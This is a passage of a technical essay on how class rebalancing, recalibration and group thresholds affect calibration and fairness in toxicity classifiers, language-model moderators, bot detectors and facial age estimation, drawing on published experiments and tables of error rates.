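| SMOTE, then Platt scaling | 0.021 | 0.004 |

Removing common examples did by far the most damage. On the most unbalanced dataset, it left scores about 40 percentage points away from the true rates on average. That dataset has only 34 positive records, so removal left about 50 records for training. Liu blames the small sample more than the removal itself, because a second model trained on a random balanced sample of the same size had a similar error, 0.397. But that sample was balanced too, so the comparison can't separate the effect of having few records from the effect of a false base rate. A model that learned nothing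 from balanced data and scored every record 0.5 would have an error of about 0.49 on this dataset.

Recalibration left the SMOTE models better calibrated than models trained on unbalanced data. It also lowered their AUC from 0.867 to 0.848, partly because Liu set aside 30 percent of the training data to fit the curve. Liu didn't test recalibration on the models trained after removal, which had worsened the most.

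The base-rate formula failed on SMOTE. With gradient boosting, it raised the average error from 0.090 to 0.096, while isotonic regression cut the error to 0.026. Liu attributes the failure to SMOTE's synthetic positive examples, which change what positives look like as well as how common they are. The formula may also have overcorrected. SMOTE had raised the calibration error of these models by less than 0.01, so their scores had probably shifted much less than the formula corrects for. The same problem could occur when scores shift less than expected for other reasons, such as a model memorising repeated examples. Before relying on corrected scores, a team can compare them with the labels in a test sample.

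Recalibration needs trustworthy labels. *Calibrate, Don't Retrain* (2026) describes an argument that expected calibration error is unsound when annotators disagree, because the majority label is no longer a valid reference. The proposed alternative adjusts scores towards the share of people who would call a post a violation. That share is more informative than a yes-or-no label for the reclaimed slurs on which annotators barely agreed.

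### An experiment on Civil Comments

Liu's models classified tabular data, and a text classifier can behave differently. Surana (2026), in *Fair and Calibrated Toxicity Detection with Robust Training and Abstention*, trained DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, on data drawn from 200,000 Civil Comments, about 8 percent of which were toxic. Surana trained one model in the ordinary way, one with cell weights, and one with group DRO, which concentrates on the cells with the highest loss. Each cell combined a comment's class with the first identity mentioned in the comment, so there were many more than four cells. Surana tested the models on 20,000 other comments.

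With ordinary training, the calibration error was only 0.013 overall, and 5.35 percent of decisions were wrong. The results were much worse for comments that mention white people. In the table, the calibration gap is the calibration error for these comments minus that for comments that mention no identity. The error gap is the same difference in the share of wrong decisions at a threshold of 0.5.

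| Comments that mention white people | Ordinary training | Cell weights | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| BPSN AUC | 0.780 | 0.884 | 0.866 |
| BNSP AUC | 0.948 | 0.830 | 0.855 |
| Calibration gap | 0.077 | 0.232 | 0.017 |
| Error gap | 19.9 points | 21.7 points | 20.5 points |
| Average score of harmless comments | 0.21 | 0.13 | 0.25 |
| Harmless comments scoring above 0.9 | 0.5% | 10.4% | 9.3% |
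| Harmless comments scoring above 0.99 | 0% | 3.8% | 3.3% |

The ranking measures moved as in the earlier worked example. With cell weights, BPSN AUC (the warning sign for wrongful flags) rose for all eight identities Surana tested, and BNSP AUC (the one for missed violations) fell for all four that had enough toxic comments to measure it. A team that looked only at BPSN AUC would have reported success, although the error gap had hardly changed. For other identities, the error gap fell from 16.5 to 12.6 points for gay and lesbian people and rose from 16.7 to 22.8 points for Black people.

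Group DRO nearly closed the calibration gap by making calibration worse for comments that mention no identity, where the error rose from 0.010 to 0.118.

The changes in harmless comments' scores are the most worrying result. Balancing these cells should have raised all their scores slightly, because fewer than half of the comments that mention white people are toxic. Instead, most scores fell while a minority rose close to 1. "Cops shoot white folks about half as often as black folks", which raters considered harmless, went from 0.68 to 0.99. A likely cause is that the model memorised heavily weighted comments and became overconfident. The base-rate formula can't correct these changes, because it moves every score in a group in the same direction.

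These groups are small, with 276 test comments mentioning white people, 247 mentioning Muslims, 146 mentioning Black people and 83 mentioning Jews. The percentages in the table imply about 183 harmless comments that mention white people, so the rise from 0.5 to 10.4 percent is from one comment to about 19. That rise is too large to be chance, but the true value of the 10.4 percent figure could plausibly be anywhere from 7 to 16 percent. Small groups also inflate measured calibration error. When 83 comments are spread over the 15 score ranges Surana used, even a perfectly calibrated model will appear noticeably miscalibrated, so the gaps under ordinary training are probably overstated. The tripling of the gap under cell weights is better evidence, since both models scored the same comments.

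### Automatic removal and human review

If a platform removed every comment scoring above 0.9, the ordinary model would remove about 5 of every 1,000 harmless comments that mention white people, and the reweighted model would remove about 104. At a threshold of 0.99, the reweighted model would still remove 38. Surana doesn't report how many toxic comments score that high, so it isn't clear whether an even higher threshold would catch enough abuse to be useful. Surana considers reweighting the more defensible of the two fairness methods, but for a platform that removes posts automatically, ordinary training looks safer on these figures.

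Rebalancing can also send the wrong posts to human reviewers. Platforms usually have people review the posts about which the model is least certain, and engineers often measure certainty as the score's distance from 0.5. After class balancing, 0.5 no longer marks the most uncertain posts. In CivilComments, a class-balanced score of 0.5 corresponds to an 11 percent chance of toxicity, while comments that are equally likely to be toxic or harmless score about 0.89. Reviewers who work through scores around 0.5 will therefore see mostly harmless comments, and the system will decide the most uncertain cases without human review.

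Surana also tested this kind of referral, and it worked well overall for the ordinary model. The table shows the results as the model referred more of its least certain decisions.

| Decisions left to the model | Overall error | Gap, white people | Gap, Muslims | Gap, women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 5.35% | 19.9 points | 9.3 points | 3.6 points |
| 90% | 2.41% | 13.1 points | 2.2 points | 2.0 points |
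| 80% | 1.26% | 13.5 points | 0.8 points | 1.1 points |
| 70% | 0.75% | 11.4 points | 3.7 points | 0.1 points |

Referring 30 percent of comments to human reviewers removed most errors, but the gap for comments that mention white people stayed above 11 points because the model assigned high confidence to many of its mistakes. Referral also helped the reweighted model, though less. Under group DRO, the error rate on the comments left to the model rose as it referred more, so reviewers would have spent their time on comments it was less likely to get wrong.

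A platform can use labelled data to choose which scores send a post to human review, such as the scores at which 30 to 70 percent of posts in each group violate the rules. It also needs people to check a random sample of confident removals, because posts that the model wrongly scores at 0.99 never enter the review queue.

### A separate threshold for each group

If balancing mostly shifts the model's scores, a platform could adjust the thresholds instead of retraining the model. Hardt and colleagues proposed this in 2016. Their method uses a trained model's scores, a labelled sample and each example's group to find a decision rule for each group that equalises the chosen error rates across groups.

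In the bell-curve example, thresholds on the unbalanced model's scores can reproduce the decisions of every balanced model.

| To match the decisions of | Threshold, identity mentioned | Threshold, no identity |
|---|---|---|
| No balancing | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Class balancing | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| Kamiran-Calders reweighting | 0.61 | 0.40 |
| Cell balancing | 0.16 | 0.08 |

Kamiran-Calders reweighting therefore has the same effect as requiring 61 percent certainty to flag a comment that mentions an identity and 40 percent to flag any other comment. Writing the thresholds down makes that policy visible, and the platform can change them in minutes when base rates change.

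Group thresholds need less labelled data than balancing, but applying them requires identifying the group when each post is moderated, and an author's group usually has to be guessed. Someone also has to decide which threshold applies to a post that mentions both women and Muslims. The labelled sample still has to be large enough to estimate each group's false positive rate accurately. If 10 of 500 harmless posts in a group score above a threshold, the measured rate is 2 percent, but the true rate could easily be between 1 and 3.6 percent.

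Surana got discouraging results from setting a separate threshold for each identity. With ordinary training, this reduced the error gap for white people only from 19.9 to 19.7 points and increased the gap for Muslims from 9.3 to 11.2. But Surana chose the thresholds to equalise total error, which combines wrongful flags and missed violations. A group with more toxic comments and harder cases will have more errors at almost any threshold. The experiment doesn't show whether group thresholds could have equalised FPR alone, which is an easier target. It does show that thresholds are limited, because none can separate harmless comments from toxic ones that the model scores lower.

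### Objections to group thresholds

Setting the threshold at 0.61 for comments that mention an identity and 0.40 for those that don't looks like unequal treatment, because a comment that scores 0.5 stays up only if it mentions an identity. One defense is that the model raises a comment's score just for mentioning an identity. Without that increase, the comment with the mention would show weaker evidence of abuse than the one without, so the two thresholds hold both writers to the same standard. Someone who values calibration can answer that both comments are equally likely to be toxic, and that the people targeted by the first deserve the same protection. Reweighting doesn't avoid this disagreement, because it makes the same trade inside the model, where fewer people will notice it.

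Abusers might also insert an identity word to qualify for the higher threshold. In the worked example they would gain nothing, because the word raises the score by exactly as much as it raises the threshold. But a real model may raise the score much less for some identity words than for others. If all identity words shared one threshold, abusers could insert the words that raise the score least to avoid being flagged.

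Equalising both error rates can require a platform to decide some posts at random, which is harder to defend. In the earlier example with coded language, a platform could match the two groups' error rates by tossing a coin for about one in five posts that mention no identity, because the model judges those posts more accurately. Few users would accept the random removal of their post as fair. Equalising only FPR avoids the coin tosses but leaves a gap in missed violations, which the platform can then try to close with better training examples.

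Whether it is legal to set different thresholds for different groups depends on the country and on how the groups are defined. US employment law forbids employers from using different cutoff scores on hiring tests based on race, religion or sex. That rule doesn't govern moderation, but it shows that lawmakers have rejected the idea in another field. European data protection law restricts the processing of data about ethnic origin, religion and sexual orientation, so thresholds based on guesses about authors are especially risky. Thresholds based on the words in a post don't require a record of who wrote it. Balancing the training data has an advantage here because it uses group labels only in training.

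### Commercial classifiers

Many platforms buy their classifier and can't change its training data. Thresholds are one of the few things they control, and they may have to choose new ones whenever they switch supplier. Perspective API will close on December 31, 2026, without direct migration help for its users, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*.

In *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) sent more than five million queries to five commercial services in 2024. The test sets contained equal numbers of hateful and harmless texts. The table compares four of the services on Civil Comments and on ToxiGen, a collection of mostly machine-written statements in which the hate is often implicit.

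| Service | Civil Comments, FPR | Civil Comments, FNR | ToxiGen, FPR | ToxiGen, FNR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Comprehend | 7.5% | 8.1% | 7.2% | 51.9% |
| Google Natural Language | 58.4% | 1.8% | 39.1% | 35.5% |
| Microsoft Azure | 20.4% | 28.1% | 16.4% | 63.9% |
| Perspective | 3.3% | 20.9% | 1.2% | 75.4% |

Perspective missed three quarters of the hateful statements in ToxiGen even though its AUC on ToxiGen was 0.83, so a lower threshold would have caught many more. The researchers also suspected that threshold settings caused some of the errors. But using one threshold for everyone would leave the differences between groups. In the researchers' tests, replacing the majority-group term with "gay" in otherwise identical sentences raised scores by an average of 0.24, while terms for Latino people usually lowered them slightly. Google's service flagged 385 of 400 ToxiGen statements about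 Jews, although half of the 400 were harmless.

Achara and Chhabra (2025), in *Watching the AI Watchdogs*, tested the effect of raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.7. The gap in flag rates between groups narrowed for Perspective and widened for Google's service. At 0.5, Google's service had looked the fairest of the four tested, probably because it flagged so many comments in every group that the rates had little room to differ. These results show that platforms can't assume a supplier's recommended threshold suits every group. Because the study measured only flag rates, it doesn't show which comments the services got wrong.

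### Language models as moderators

A general language model that reads a written policy has the same problems, even though the platform has no training set to rebalance. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) tested several open models on the same items from seven safety benchmarks. Llama-3.1-8B flagged 85 percent of the harmless items, while OLMo-2-7B missed 54 percent of the harmful ones. All six general-purpose models were overconfident. Temperature scaling, which divides every log-odds score by the same number, reduced their calibration error to between a third and a sixth of its original size. But it leaves a score of 0.5 unchanged, so it can't undo the shift from class balancing. About half of the benchmark items were harmful, so even a model that is well calibrated on them will overstate the risk on a platform where 1 percent of posts break the rules. The base-rate formula applies to such a model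 as it does to a balanced classifier.

Averages like these can hide large differences between groups. In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) ran three guardrail models (language models trained to detect unsafe text) on web sentences that at least one simpler filter had already flagged.

| Guardrail model | Flagged, cisgender mentions | Flagged, transgender mentions |
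|---|---|---|
| Llama-Guard | 21.5% | 38.1% |
| MD-Judge | 33.0% | 48.1% |
| Qwen3Guard | 43.6% | 68.3% |

These are flag rates, so some of the difference could arise because a larger share of the text about transgender people is harmful. That seems unlikely to explain most of it. In a sample of 500 sentences, two annotators would have kept 91.3 percent of the sentences the guardrails flagged, although the sample deliberately included many that the systems disagreed on.

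The evidence that rewriting the instructions helps is mixed. Wang and Song added a definition of hate speech that explicitly lists sex as a protected characteristic. Hy4 Preview's extra misses for statements about women fell from 8.3 to 6.7 percentage points, a change that could be due to chance. The definition didn't list immigration status, and the model's extra misses for immigrants rose from 2.9 to 6.7 points. For some of the new misses, the model's stated reason was that immigrants weren't on the list. A platform that edits its policy for one group therefore needs to retest the others. By contrast, *When to Invoke* (2026) reports that a prompt-based method called FairToT reduced disparities on three datasets without retraining.

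Chance and Chang (2026), in *Policy Over Purpose*, tested eight language-model systems on 300 posts containing slurs. The systems' agreement with community members was close to chance, and it was worst for the n-word. WildGuard, a model built for moderation, flagged every reclaimed use as harmful. Adding definitions to the prompt helped GPT-4o and Gemma 2 but made Llama 3 less accurate. When the researchers added a sentence for ShieldGemma saying that reclaimed language is allowed, the model's average score fell by 0.13 for reclaimed uses and by 0.06 for derogatory ones. It wrongly flagged fewer reclaimed posts, but Chance and Chang judged that it was no better at telling reclaimed uses from derogatory ones. Adding the sentence worked much like raising the threshold, with the same risk of missing real abuse. These models are now old, and newer ones may use context better.

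Some models' stated confidence is a better guide than others' to which of these decisions people should review. In Wang and Song's tests, GLM-5.3-Flash was usually less confident when it was wrong, but MiniMax M3.1 Flash reported confidence of at least 0.9 for 84 percent of its mistakes. Confidence in wrong answers was also similar whichever group a statement targeted, so sending uncertain cases to human reviewers wouldn't close the gap for women.

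### Rebalancing on top of a closed model

A platform can still rebalance if it trains its own small model on the closed system's outputs. In *Debiasing Text Safety Classifiers through a Fairness-Aware Ensemble*, Sturman, Joshi and colleagues (2024) trained a random forest using 34 scores, such as "identity attack" and "insult", from three existing classifiers as inputs, without the text itself. The forest learns from a small labelled dataset how much weight to give each score.

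The researchers first trained a version on ordinary data and measured its average score for safe and unsafe text about each group. They then made copies of the training examples with other identities swapped in, and drew more examples from the groups where the first version had the largest errors, so they rebalanced by measured error instead of group size. After retraining, the forest relied less on "identity attack" and on another score that tended to be too high for safe text about Black people. The hate score for a request for advice to someone coming out as gay fell from 0.50 to 0.02, and the score for a request for a letter threatening Latinos rose from 0.11 to 0.94.

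Sturman and colleagues also measured how much scores varied between versions of a text that differed only in the identity mentioned. That variance fell by 66 percent for hate and 62 percent for violence. For hate, precision-recall AUC fell by 1.8 percent on the original test data and rose by 13.9 percent on the data with swapped identities. The comparison can't separate the effect of the swapped copies from the effect of the extra sampling. It also doesn't include error rates at a threshold, so it can't show how many wrongful flags disappeared.

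The same approach could work with a language model that provides numerical scores, although this experiment didn't test that. Some commercial models report only a verdict and a stated confidence, which gives the small model less information. If the platform can fine-tune its moderator, it can balance the fine-tuning examples. If neither option is available, it can collect equal numbers of violating and harmless posts about each group and use them to choose thresholds. The artificial mix doesn't distort FPR and FNR, but the platform needs to adjust precision and probabilities to match live violation rates.

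A small model can't recover information that the closed system's scores leave out. If every useful score is biased against the same group, Sturman and colleagues expect that making the ensemble fairer will reduce its accuracy. They also warn that the ensemble may need retraining whenever a supplier makes a significant update. A platform that feeds Perspective's scores into such a model will have to rebuild it when Perspective closes.

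## Rebalancing when the system classifies users

When a platform wrongly suspends an account or classifies its owner as a child, the mistake affects everything that person does there, whereas a user who loses a harmless post can write another. Some systems penalise an account based on how many of its posts have been flagged. Others classify the account itself, using its profile, its behaviour or a photograph of its owner.

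### Three flags and a suspension

Suppose a platform suspends any account that collects three flags. The false positive rate (FPR) is 1 percent for posts by one group and 2 percent for posts by another. Assume that these users post only harmless things, and that the system's mistakes are independent, so one wrongful flag doesn't make the next more likely. If a user writes n posts and the FPR is f, the chance of at least three flags is

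1 − (1 − f)ⁿ − n × f × (1 − f)ⁿ⁻¹ − [n(n − 1) / 2] × f² × (1 − f)ⁿ⁻²

| Harmless posts per user | Suspended at 1% FPR | Suspended at 2% FPR | Ratio | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 7.0 | 0.6 points |
| 100 | 7.9% | 32.3% | 4.1 | 24 points |
| 500 | 87.7% | 99.7% | 1.1 | 12 points |

After 100 posts, a one-point gap in false positive rates becomes a 24-point gap in wrongful suspension rates. The rule also puts frequent posters at greater risk, and almost everyone who writes 500 harmless posts loses their account. Letting old flags expire would reduce both problems.

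Rebalancing can help here or do a lot of damage, even if it gives both groups the same FPR. If it brought both groups to an FPR of 1.5 percent, 19 percent of users with 100 posts in each group would lose their accounts. If it brought both to 5 percent, as a method that also catches more violations might, 88 percent would lose them.

Mistakes are rarely independent, because someone whose dialect the classifier misreads will keep using that dialect. Suppose a tenth of the second group write in such a dialect and have an FPR of 20 percent, while the rest have an FPR of zero. The group's average is still 2 percent. Among users with 20 posts, 7.9 percent now lose their accounts, compared with 0.7 percent if everyone had an FPR of 2 percent. Among users with 100 posts, the share falls from 32 percent to 10 percent, but everyone suspended writes in that dialect. A platform therefore has to count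 suspensions to measure its suspension gap, because it can't calculate the gap from post-level error rates.

Accumulation also makes missed violations less serious. If a user writes ten violating posts and the system misses 40 percent of such posts, the user still has about a 99 percent chance of reaching three flags. A platform that mainly wants to stop repeat offenders can therefore use a strict threshold for each post, and has less reason to use class balancing. But if someone makes a single threat, the system has to catch that one post.

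### Labels from past enforcement

Engineers who train an account classifier often have no better labels than the platform's own history, so they treat suspended accounts as violating and surviving accounts as harmless. Suppose two groups each have 10,000 accounts, 200 of which violate the rules. An old system catches 160 violators in each group, but also suspends 98 harmless accounts in one group and 392 in the other. The base rates in the labels are then 2.6 and 5.5 percent, although the true rate is 2 percent in both groups. The 40 violators that the system missed in each group are also labeled harmless.

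Successful appeals correct some of these labels, but perhaps not evenly. If 60 percent of the wrongly suspended users in the first group appeal and win, but only 20 percent in the second group do, 39 wrong labels remain in the first group and 314 in the second. The second group started with four times as many wrong labels as the first and now has eight times as many. A new model trained on this history will learn the pattern, and balancing can amplify it, as it does with annotators' mistakes.

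Enforcement also removes evidence. *Russian propaganda on social media during the 2022 invasion of Ukraine* (2022) used Botometer, a tool that uses an account's profile, network and language to estimate how likely it is to be a bot. Botometer returned scores for only 62.5 percent of users. The study's comparison of bots with humans excluded accounts that the researchers couldn't match because of Twitter's moderation. If Twitter had removed the most obvious bots first, the remaining accounts would give a misleading picture of what bots look like.

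A platform has an advantage over outside researchers because it can save a copy of each account as it stood when the system classified it. It can then pay people to review a random sample of accounts, including ones the old system never flagged.

### People mistaken for bots

Most public evidence on bot detection comes from research tools, and platforms' own detectors may behave differently. *Online Human-Bot Interactions* (2017) reports an FPR of 15 percent and a false negative rate (FNR) of 11 percent, measured against human judgements. According to *Fame for sale* (2015), Twitter estimated in 2013 that false or spam accounts were less than 5 percent of its monthly active users. With those error rates and a 5 percent base rate, about three in four flagged accounts would belong to people.

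The mistakes followed patterns. In a sample, the researchers found unusually active users, organisations whose staff share an account, and people who automatically repost from other platforms. The detector also tended to give high scores to people who tweet in several languages, so the public version has an additional classifier that ignores language-dependent features.

Botometer had similar trouble with Arabic accounts. *Hateful People or Hateful Bots?* (2019), a study of accounts that spread religious hatred, found that Botometer did better than average but gave high bot scores to people who were new to Twitter or had few followers. Putting a hashtag in every tweet and having fake followers also seemed to raise the score. Anyone can buy fake followers for someone else's account, so a rival might be able to get a real person flagged as a bot.

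These groups matter for fairness even though few of them appear in discrimination law. Recent migrants, for example, may be both multilingual and new to a platform. But the researchers found these patterns by looking at individual errors, which doesn't show how much the false positive rate differs between languages or regions.

A detector can do well on average and still fail on particular kinds of account. The propaganda study cites an AUC of 0.96 for Botometer, but *Investigating the Validity of Botometer-based Social Bot Studies* (2022) reports that Botometer misclassified 10.5 percent of NASA-related accounts as bots. In January 2021 it gave @POTUS, the US president's official account, a bot score of 3.2 out of 5. The paper attributes such errors partly to Botometer's training data, in which people had rated many accounts as bots that clearly weren't automated.

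### What class balance does to bot detectors

Suppose a model trained on unbalanced data gives a week-old account with few followers a 10 percent chance of being a bot. If 5 percent of the training accounts are bots, class balancing multiplies the odds by 19 and raises the score to 68 percent. At a threshold of 50 percent, the system flags every account like this one, even though nine in ten belong to people. These mistakes fall mostly on groups whose honest members look slightly suspicious, such as newcomers.

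Bot researchers have usually judged balancing by whether it improves detection overall. *Deep Neural Networks for Bot Detection* (2018) found significant gains from SMOTE, which generates new examples of the rare class. *Over-Sampling Strategy in Feature Space for Graphs based Class-imbalanced Bot Detection* (2023) reports good results from oversampling in a model that uses links between accounts. *Enhancing Twitter Bot Detection via Multimodal Invariant Representations* (2024) found that a well-chosen amount of oversampling improved accuracy, but the setting it used was 0.25 for one dataset and 1.50 for the other. *Fame for sale* describes earlier research in which the best class mix depended on the performance measure and sometimes contained as much as 90 percent rare examples. None of these results shows how balancing affected newcomers or multilingual users.

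The 2018 paper also combined SMOTE with two cleaning methods, which carry their own risk. One of them, edited nearest neighbours, deletes examples whose closest neighbours mostly belong to the other class. A legitimate charity that schedules its posts may have mostly bots as neighbours, so the method could delete it from the training data, leaving the model with less evidence that such accounts can be harmless. Engineers should at least keep these accounts in the test data, or the results won't show the model's errors on them.

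A dataset with equal numbers of bots and humans can also have a large imbalance among the bots. *LOBO* (2018) collected bots in families, such as the accounts of a single botnet. Its larger dataset has 105,000 bots and 105,000 ordinary users. Even after the researchers capped the three largest families at 30,000 accounts each, those three made up about 86 percent of the bots, while the smallest family had 26 accounts. For a second dataset, they took 500 bots from each of 14 families and added 7,000 users.

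Balancing by family makes a detector less dependent on one campaign, but it can't supply examples of future campaigns. Once a detector relies on account age and follower counts, bot operators can buy old accounts and fake followers. Honest newcomers won't do this, so the system may keep flagging them long after it has stopped catching the bots. The team can test how well the model handles new campaigns by leaving an entire family out of training and measuring how many of its accounts the model catches. They should also measure the false positive rate for new accounts, since a change that improves one result may worsen the other.

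### Estimating age from a face

Many age checks use a "Challenge 25" rule. Software estimates a person's age from a photograph, lets them through if the estimate is 25 or more, and otherwise asks for more proof of age. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tests such software on photographs from immigration offices and other official sources. When a minor passes, NIST calls it a false positive, but a platform searching for minors would call it a missed case, so it is safer to describe the error in plain words.

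The table gives results from the August 2025 update of the NIST report by Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues (2024), *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation*. The first six columns show the share of 17-year-olds who passed as 25 or older, by sex and region of birth. The last column shows the share of adults aged 18 to 71 who would be asked for more proof.

| Algorithm | Girls, East Africa | Girls, East Asia | Girls, East Europe | Boys, East Africa | Boys, East Asia | Boys, East Europe | Adults challenged |
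|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regula 000 | 7% | 1.3% | 2% | 0.3% | 0.2% | 0% | 12.6% |
| Yoti 003 | 11% | 12% | 5% | 1.2% | 2.0% | 0.6% | 9.2% |
| Innovatrics 001 | 17% | 1.4% | 2% | 2% | 0.4% | 0% | 12.1% |
| Dermalog 002 | 11% | 29% | 31% | 7% | 5.4% | 6% | 12.5% |
| Neurotechnology 000 | 39% | 24% | 12% | 76% | 36% | 6% | 10.7% |

Among all 14- to 17-year-olds in these photographs, 30 of the 33 algorithms passed a larger share of girls than boys. But the group passed most often varied by algorithm. Dermalog's software passed East European girls most often, while Neurotechnology's passed East African boys most often. Neurotechnology's next version cut the rate for East African boys from 76 to 12 percent, but the rate for East Asian boys stayed at 37 percent, so an improvement for one group may not help another.

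The adult figures look high partly because of the rule itself. An algorithm that estimated everyone's age perfectly would still challenge all adults aged 18 to 24, and no older adults. The figures give every year of age equal weight, and those ages make up 13 percent of the adult range, so that algorithm's figure would be 13 percent.

Raising the challenge age keeps more minors from passing, but it also means more adults are challenged. With Yoti's software, raising it from 25 to 28 cut the share of girls who passed from 5.6 to 1.4 percent and the share of boys from 0.8 to 0.3 percent. The share of adults challenged rose from 9.2 to 15.2 percent.

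If software overestimates women's ages, it will pass more girls and challenge fewer women, so the same bias puts girls at risk and inconveniences men. Newer results for adults fit this pattern. Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains* describes a May 2026 update in which the software Onfido wrongly treated 6.0 percent of women and 12.8 percent of men as too young. Both rates were among the lowest NIST had recorded, and gaps between groups were shrinking in the newest algorithms.

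Comparisons between groups must also hold age constant. One algorithm passed 2 percent of 14-year-olds as 25 or older but nearly 30 percent of 20-year-olds. If the girls in a test set are older on average than the boys, the software will seem more biased than it is. Hanaoka and colleagues warn about this imbalance in their own figures for broad age ranges. The comparison of 17-year-olds avoids most of it.

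### Skin tone and region of birth

NIST uses region of birth as a stand-in for ethnicity. It defines East Africa, for example, as Ethiopia, Kenya, Somalia, Sudan and Tanzania, so the results may not apply to Black Americans. NIST doesn't measure skin tone. Hanaoka and colleagues consider it technically unreliable to estimate skin tone from photographs, and point out that software may respond to many other features, such as the shape of the jaw.

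Australia's Age Assurance Technology Trial did consider skin tone, but its findings are disputed. The trial assessed more than 60 technologies from 48 vendors, according to the Australian Government. Biometric Update quotes a passage describing "increased false positives for users with darker skin tones or aged 16-20". Yet the final report found no significant evidence of systemic disparity between skin tone groups. Biometric Update's *Age assurance trial’s statement on bias called into question in data analysis* describes a *Guardian* analysis of the trial's data, which found the software less accurate for people with an Indigenous or south-east Asian background. These findings can all be true if error rates differ between people with similar skin tones but different ancestry.

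The law firm Squire Patton Boggs writes that the trial's report recommended larger testing datasets, including synthetic data. Larger tests would measure the gaps more precisely, but closing the gaps would also require changes to the training data, the model or the thresholds.

### Predicting age from an account

Some platforms now estimate age without a photograph. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) announced in January that ChatGPT would predict which accounts belong to people under 18. A prediction can change later and move an adult's account to the teen version, though the account stays active and the owner can prove their age, according to OpenAI. On Instagram, Meta's system can override a birthday that says the user is an adult, and Meta is now expanding it worldwide, as Ruchica S reports in *Instagram’s AI Thinks You’re a Teen. How Do You Prove It Wrong?*

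TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* reports that some adults were misclassified as teens and disliked having to provide an official ID or a selfie video to get out of teen mode. These complaints show that the errors happen, but not how often or whether they fall mostly on particular groups.

Even a low error rate could affect many adults, because they outnumber minors on most services. Suppose a tenth of accounts belong to minors, and the system identifies 80 percent of them while misclassifying 3 percent of adults. About a quarter of the accounts it moves to teen mode would then belong to adults. Equal error rates wouldn't make the harm equal, because someone with a passport can fix the mistake in minutes, while someone without ID may have to rely on a selfie check, which a young-looking adult could also fail.

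### Do balanced face datasets equalise errors?

An obvious way to reduce accuracy gaps between groups in face analysis is to train on equal numbers of people from each group. In *Rethinking Common Assumptions to Mitigate Racial Bias in Face Recognition Datasets*, Gwilliam, Hegde and colleagues (2021) tested this on face recognition, where software decides whether two photographs show the same person. They built 89 training sets, each with 5,000 people and 18 images per person, and varied only the racial mix. The table shows accuracy on 6,000 test pairs per group for four of these mixes. The groups are the dataset's own categories, and variance measures how far the four groups' accuracies are from their average.

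| Training mix | African | Asian | Caucasian | Indian | Average | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% each | 71.7% | 71.7% | 80.7% | 75.3% | 74.8% | 13.5 |
| 30% African, others equal | 73.0% | 71.8% | 79.3% | 75.2% | 74.8% | 8.2 |
| 40% African, others equal | 74.5% | 71.9% | 80.3% | 75.6% | 75.6% | 9.4 |
| 40% Caucasian, others equal | 71.6% | 71.3% | 81.4% | 74.8% | 74.8% | 16.5 |

The balanced set was neither the fairest nor the most accurate. Gwilliam and colleagues highlight the mix with 30 percent African faces, but about half of the narrowing in its accuracy gap comes from lower accuracy on Caucasian faces. The mix with 40 percent looks better despite slightly higher variance, because accuracy on African faces rises by nearly three points and no other group loses more than 0.4 points.

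Choosing a mix by variance alone can lead to odd results. Of all 89 training sets, the one with the lowest variance had 25 percent African faces, 75 percent Asian faces and no others. The variance was probably low because the model did badly on Caucasian faces. In a separate experiment, a model trained only on Asian faces was 68.7 percent accurate on Caucasian pairs, compared with 89.1 percent for a model trained on Caucasian faces.

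Small differences between the mixes may also be due to chance. In one series, moving about 83 people at a time from the Indian to the African share changed the variance from 10.4 to 12.2 and then to 8.2. The evidence is enough to reject the idea that equal numbers guarantee equal accuracy, but not to recommend 30 percent for another model.

Groups with equal numbers of people in the training data can still differ in other ways. Asian and Indian faces tended to fill more of the image in the training data than in the test data. Some groups' images were also more useful for training. Models trained on African or Caucasian faces did better on Asian test pairs than models trained on Asian faces.

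Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2018), in *Balanced Datasets Are Not Enough*, found another limit of rebalancing, using photographs of people with objects or doing activities such as cooking. They removed images until each label appeared about equally often with women and men. They then trained a second model, an "attacker", to guess a person's gender from either the labels alone or the outputs of a model trained on the images. Random guessing would be right half the time.

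| Dataset | Gender guessed from labels | Gender guessed from model outputs | F1 on the main task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects, original | 67.7% | 70.5% | 53.8 |
| Objects, balanced | 53.2% | 63.2% | 42.9 |
| Activities, original | 68.3% | 76.9% | 40.1 |
| Activities, balanced | 54.0% | 74.8% | 33.9 |

After balancing, the labels contained almost no information about gender, but the model's outputs still contained some. Wang and colleagues suggest that unlabelled details in the pictures are responsible. If children often appear in cooking pictures, and more often with women than with men, a model may treat a child as evidence of cooking and predict cooking too often for women.

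Part of the remaining gap may come from the method. The attacker had numerical scores from the model but only yes-or-no labels from the dataset, and scores carry more information. Being able to guess gender from the outputs also doesn't prove that the model makes more mistakes about women. The loss of accuracy is clearer. It probably happened because balancing removed so many images, shrinking the object dataset from about 22,800 to 6,200. A training penalty for revealing gender worked better, cutting the excess by 53 to 67 percent while lowering performance by 1.2 to 2.2 points.

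Neither experiment involved age estimation or bot detection, but the same problem could easily arise in those tasks. A team might balance bots and humans within each country and still end up with a detector that treats posting at 3 a.m. US time as suspicious.

### What carries over from posts to users

When the system classifies users, class balancing still works much like a lower threshold and still needs correcting for the live base rate, which depends on which accounts the system checks. *Fame for sale* warns that Twitter's 5 percent estimate for fake accounts can't be applied to the followers of a particular account, where fakes may be much more common.

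When a system classifies accounts, balancing groups by number of posts can leave one group represented by far fewer people than another. Suppose one group supplies 100 accounts with 1,000 posts each, and another supplies 10,000 accounts with ten posts each. The number of posts is balanced, but all the data on the first group comes from 100 people. Developers should give each account equal weight before balancing the groups, and should put all of an account's posts in either the training data or the test data. If an account's posts appear in both, the model can score well by recognising accounts from its training data.

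Adding new accounts probably helps a bot detector more than adding data from accounts already in the dataset, because the detector has to classify accounts it has never encountered. Gwilliam and colleagues found that adding images of people already in the dataset usually helped more than adding new people, but matching faces depends on learning how one person's appearance varies.

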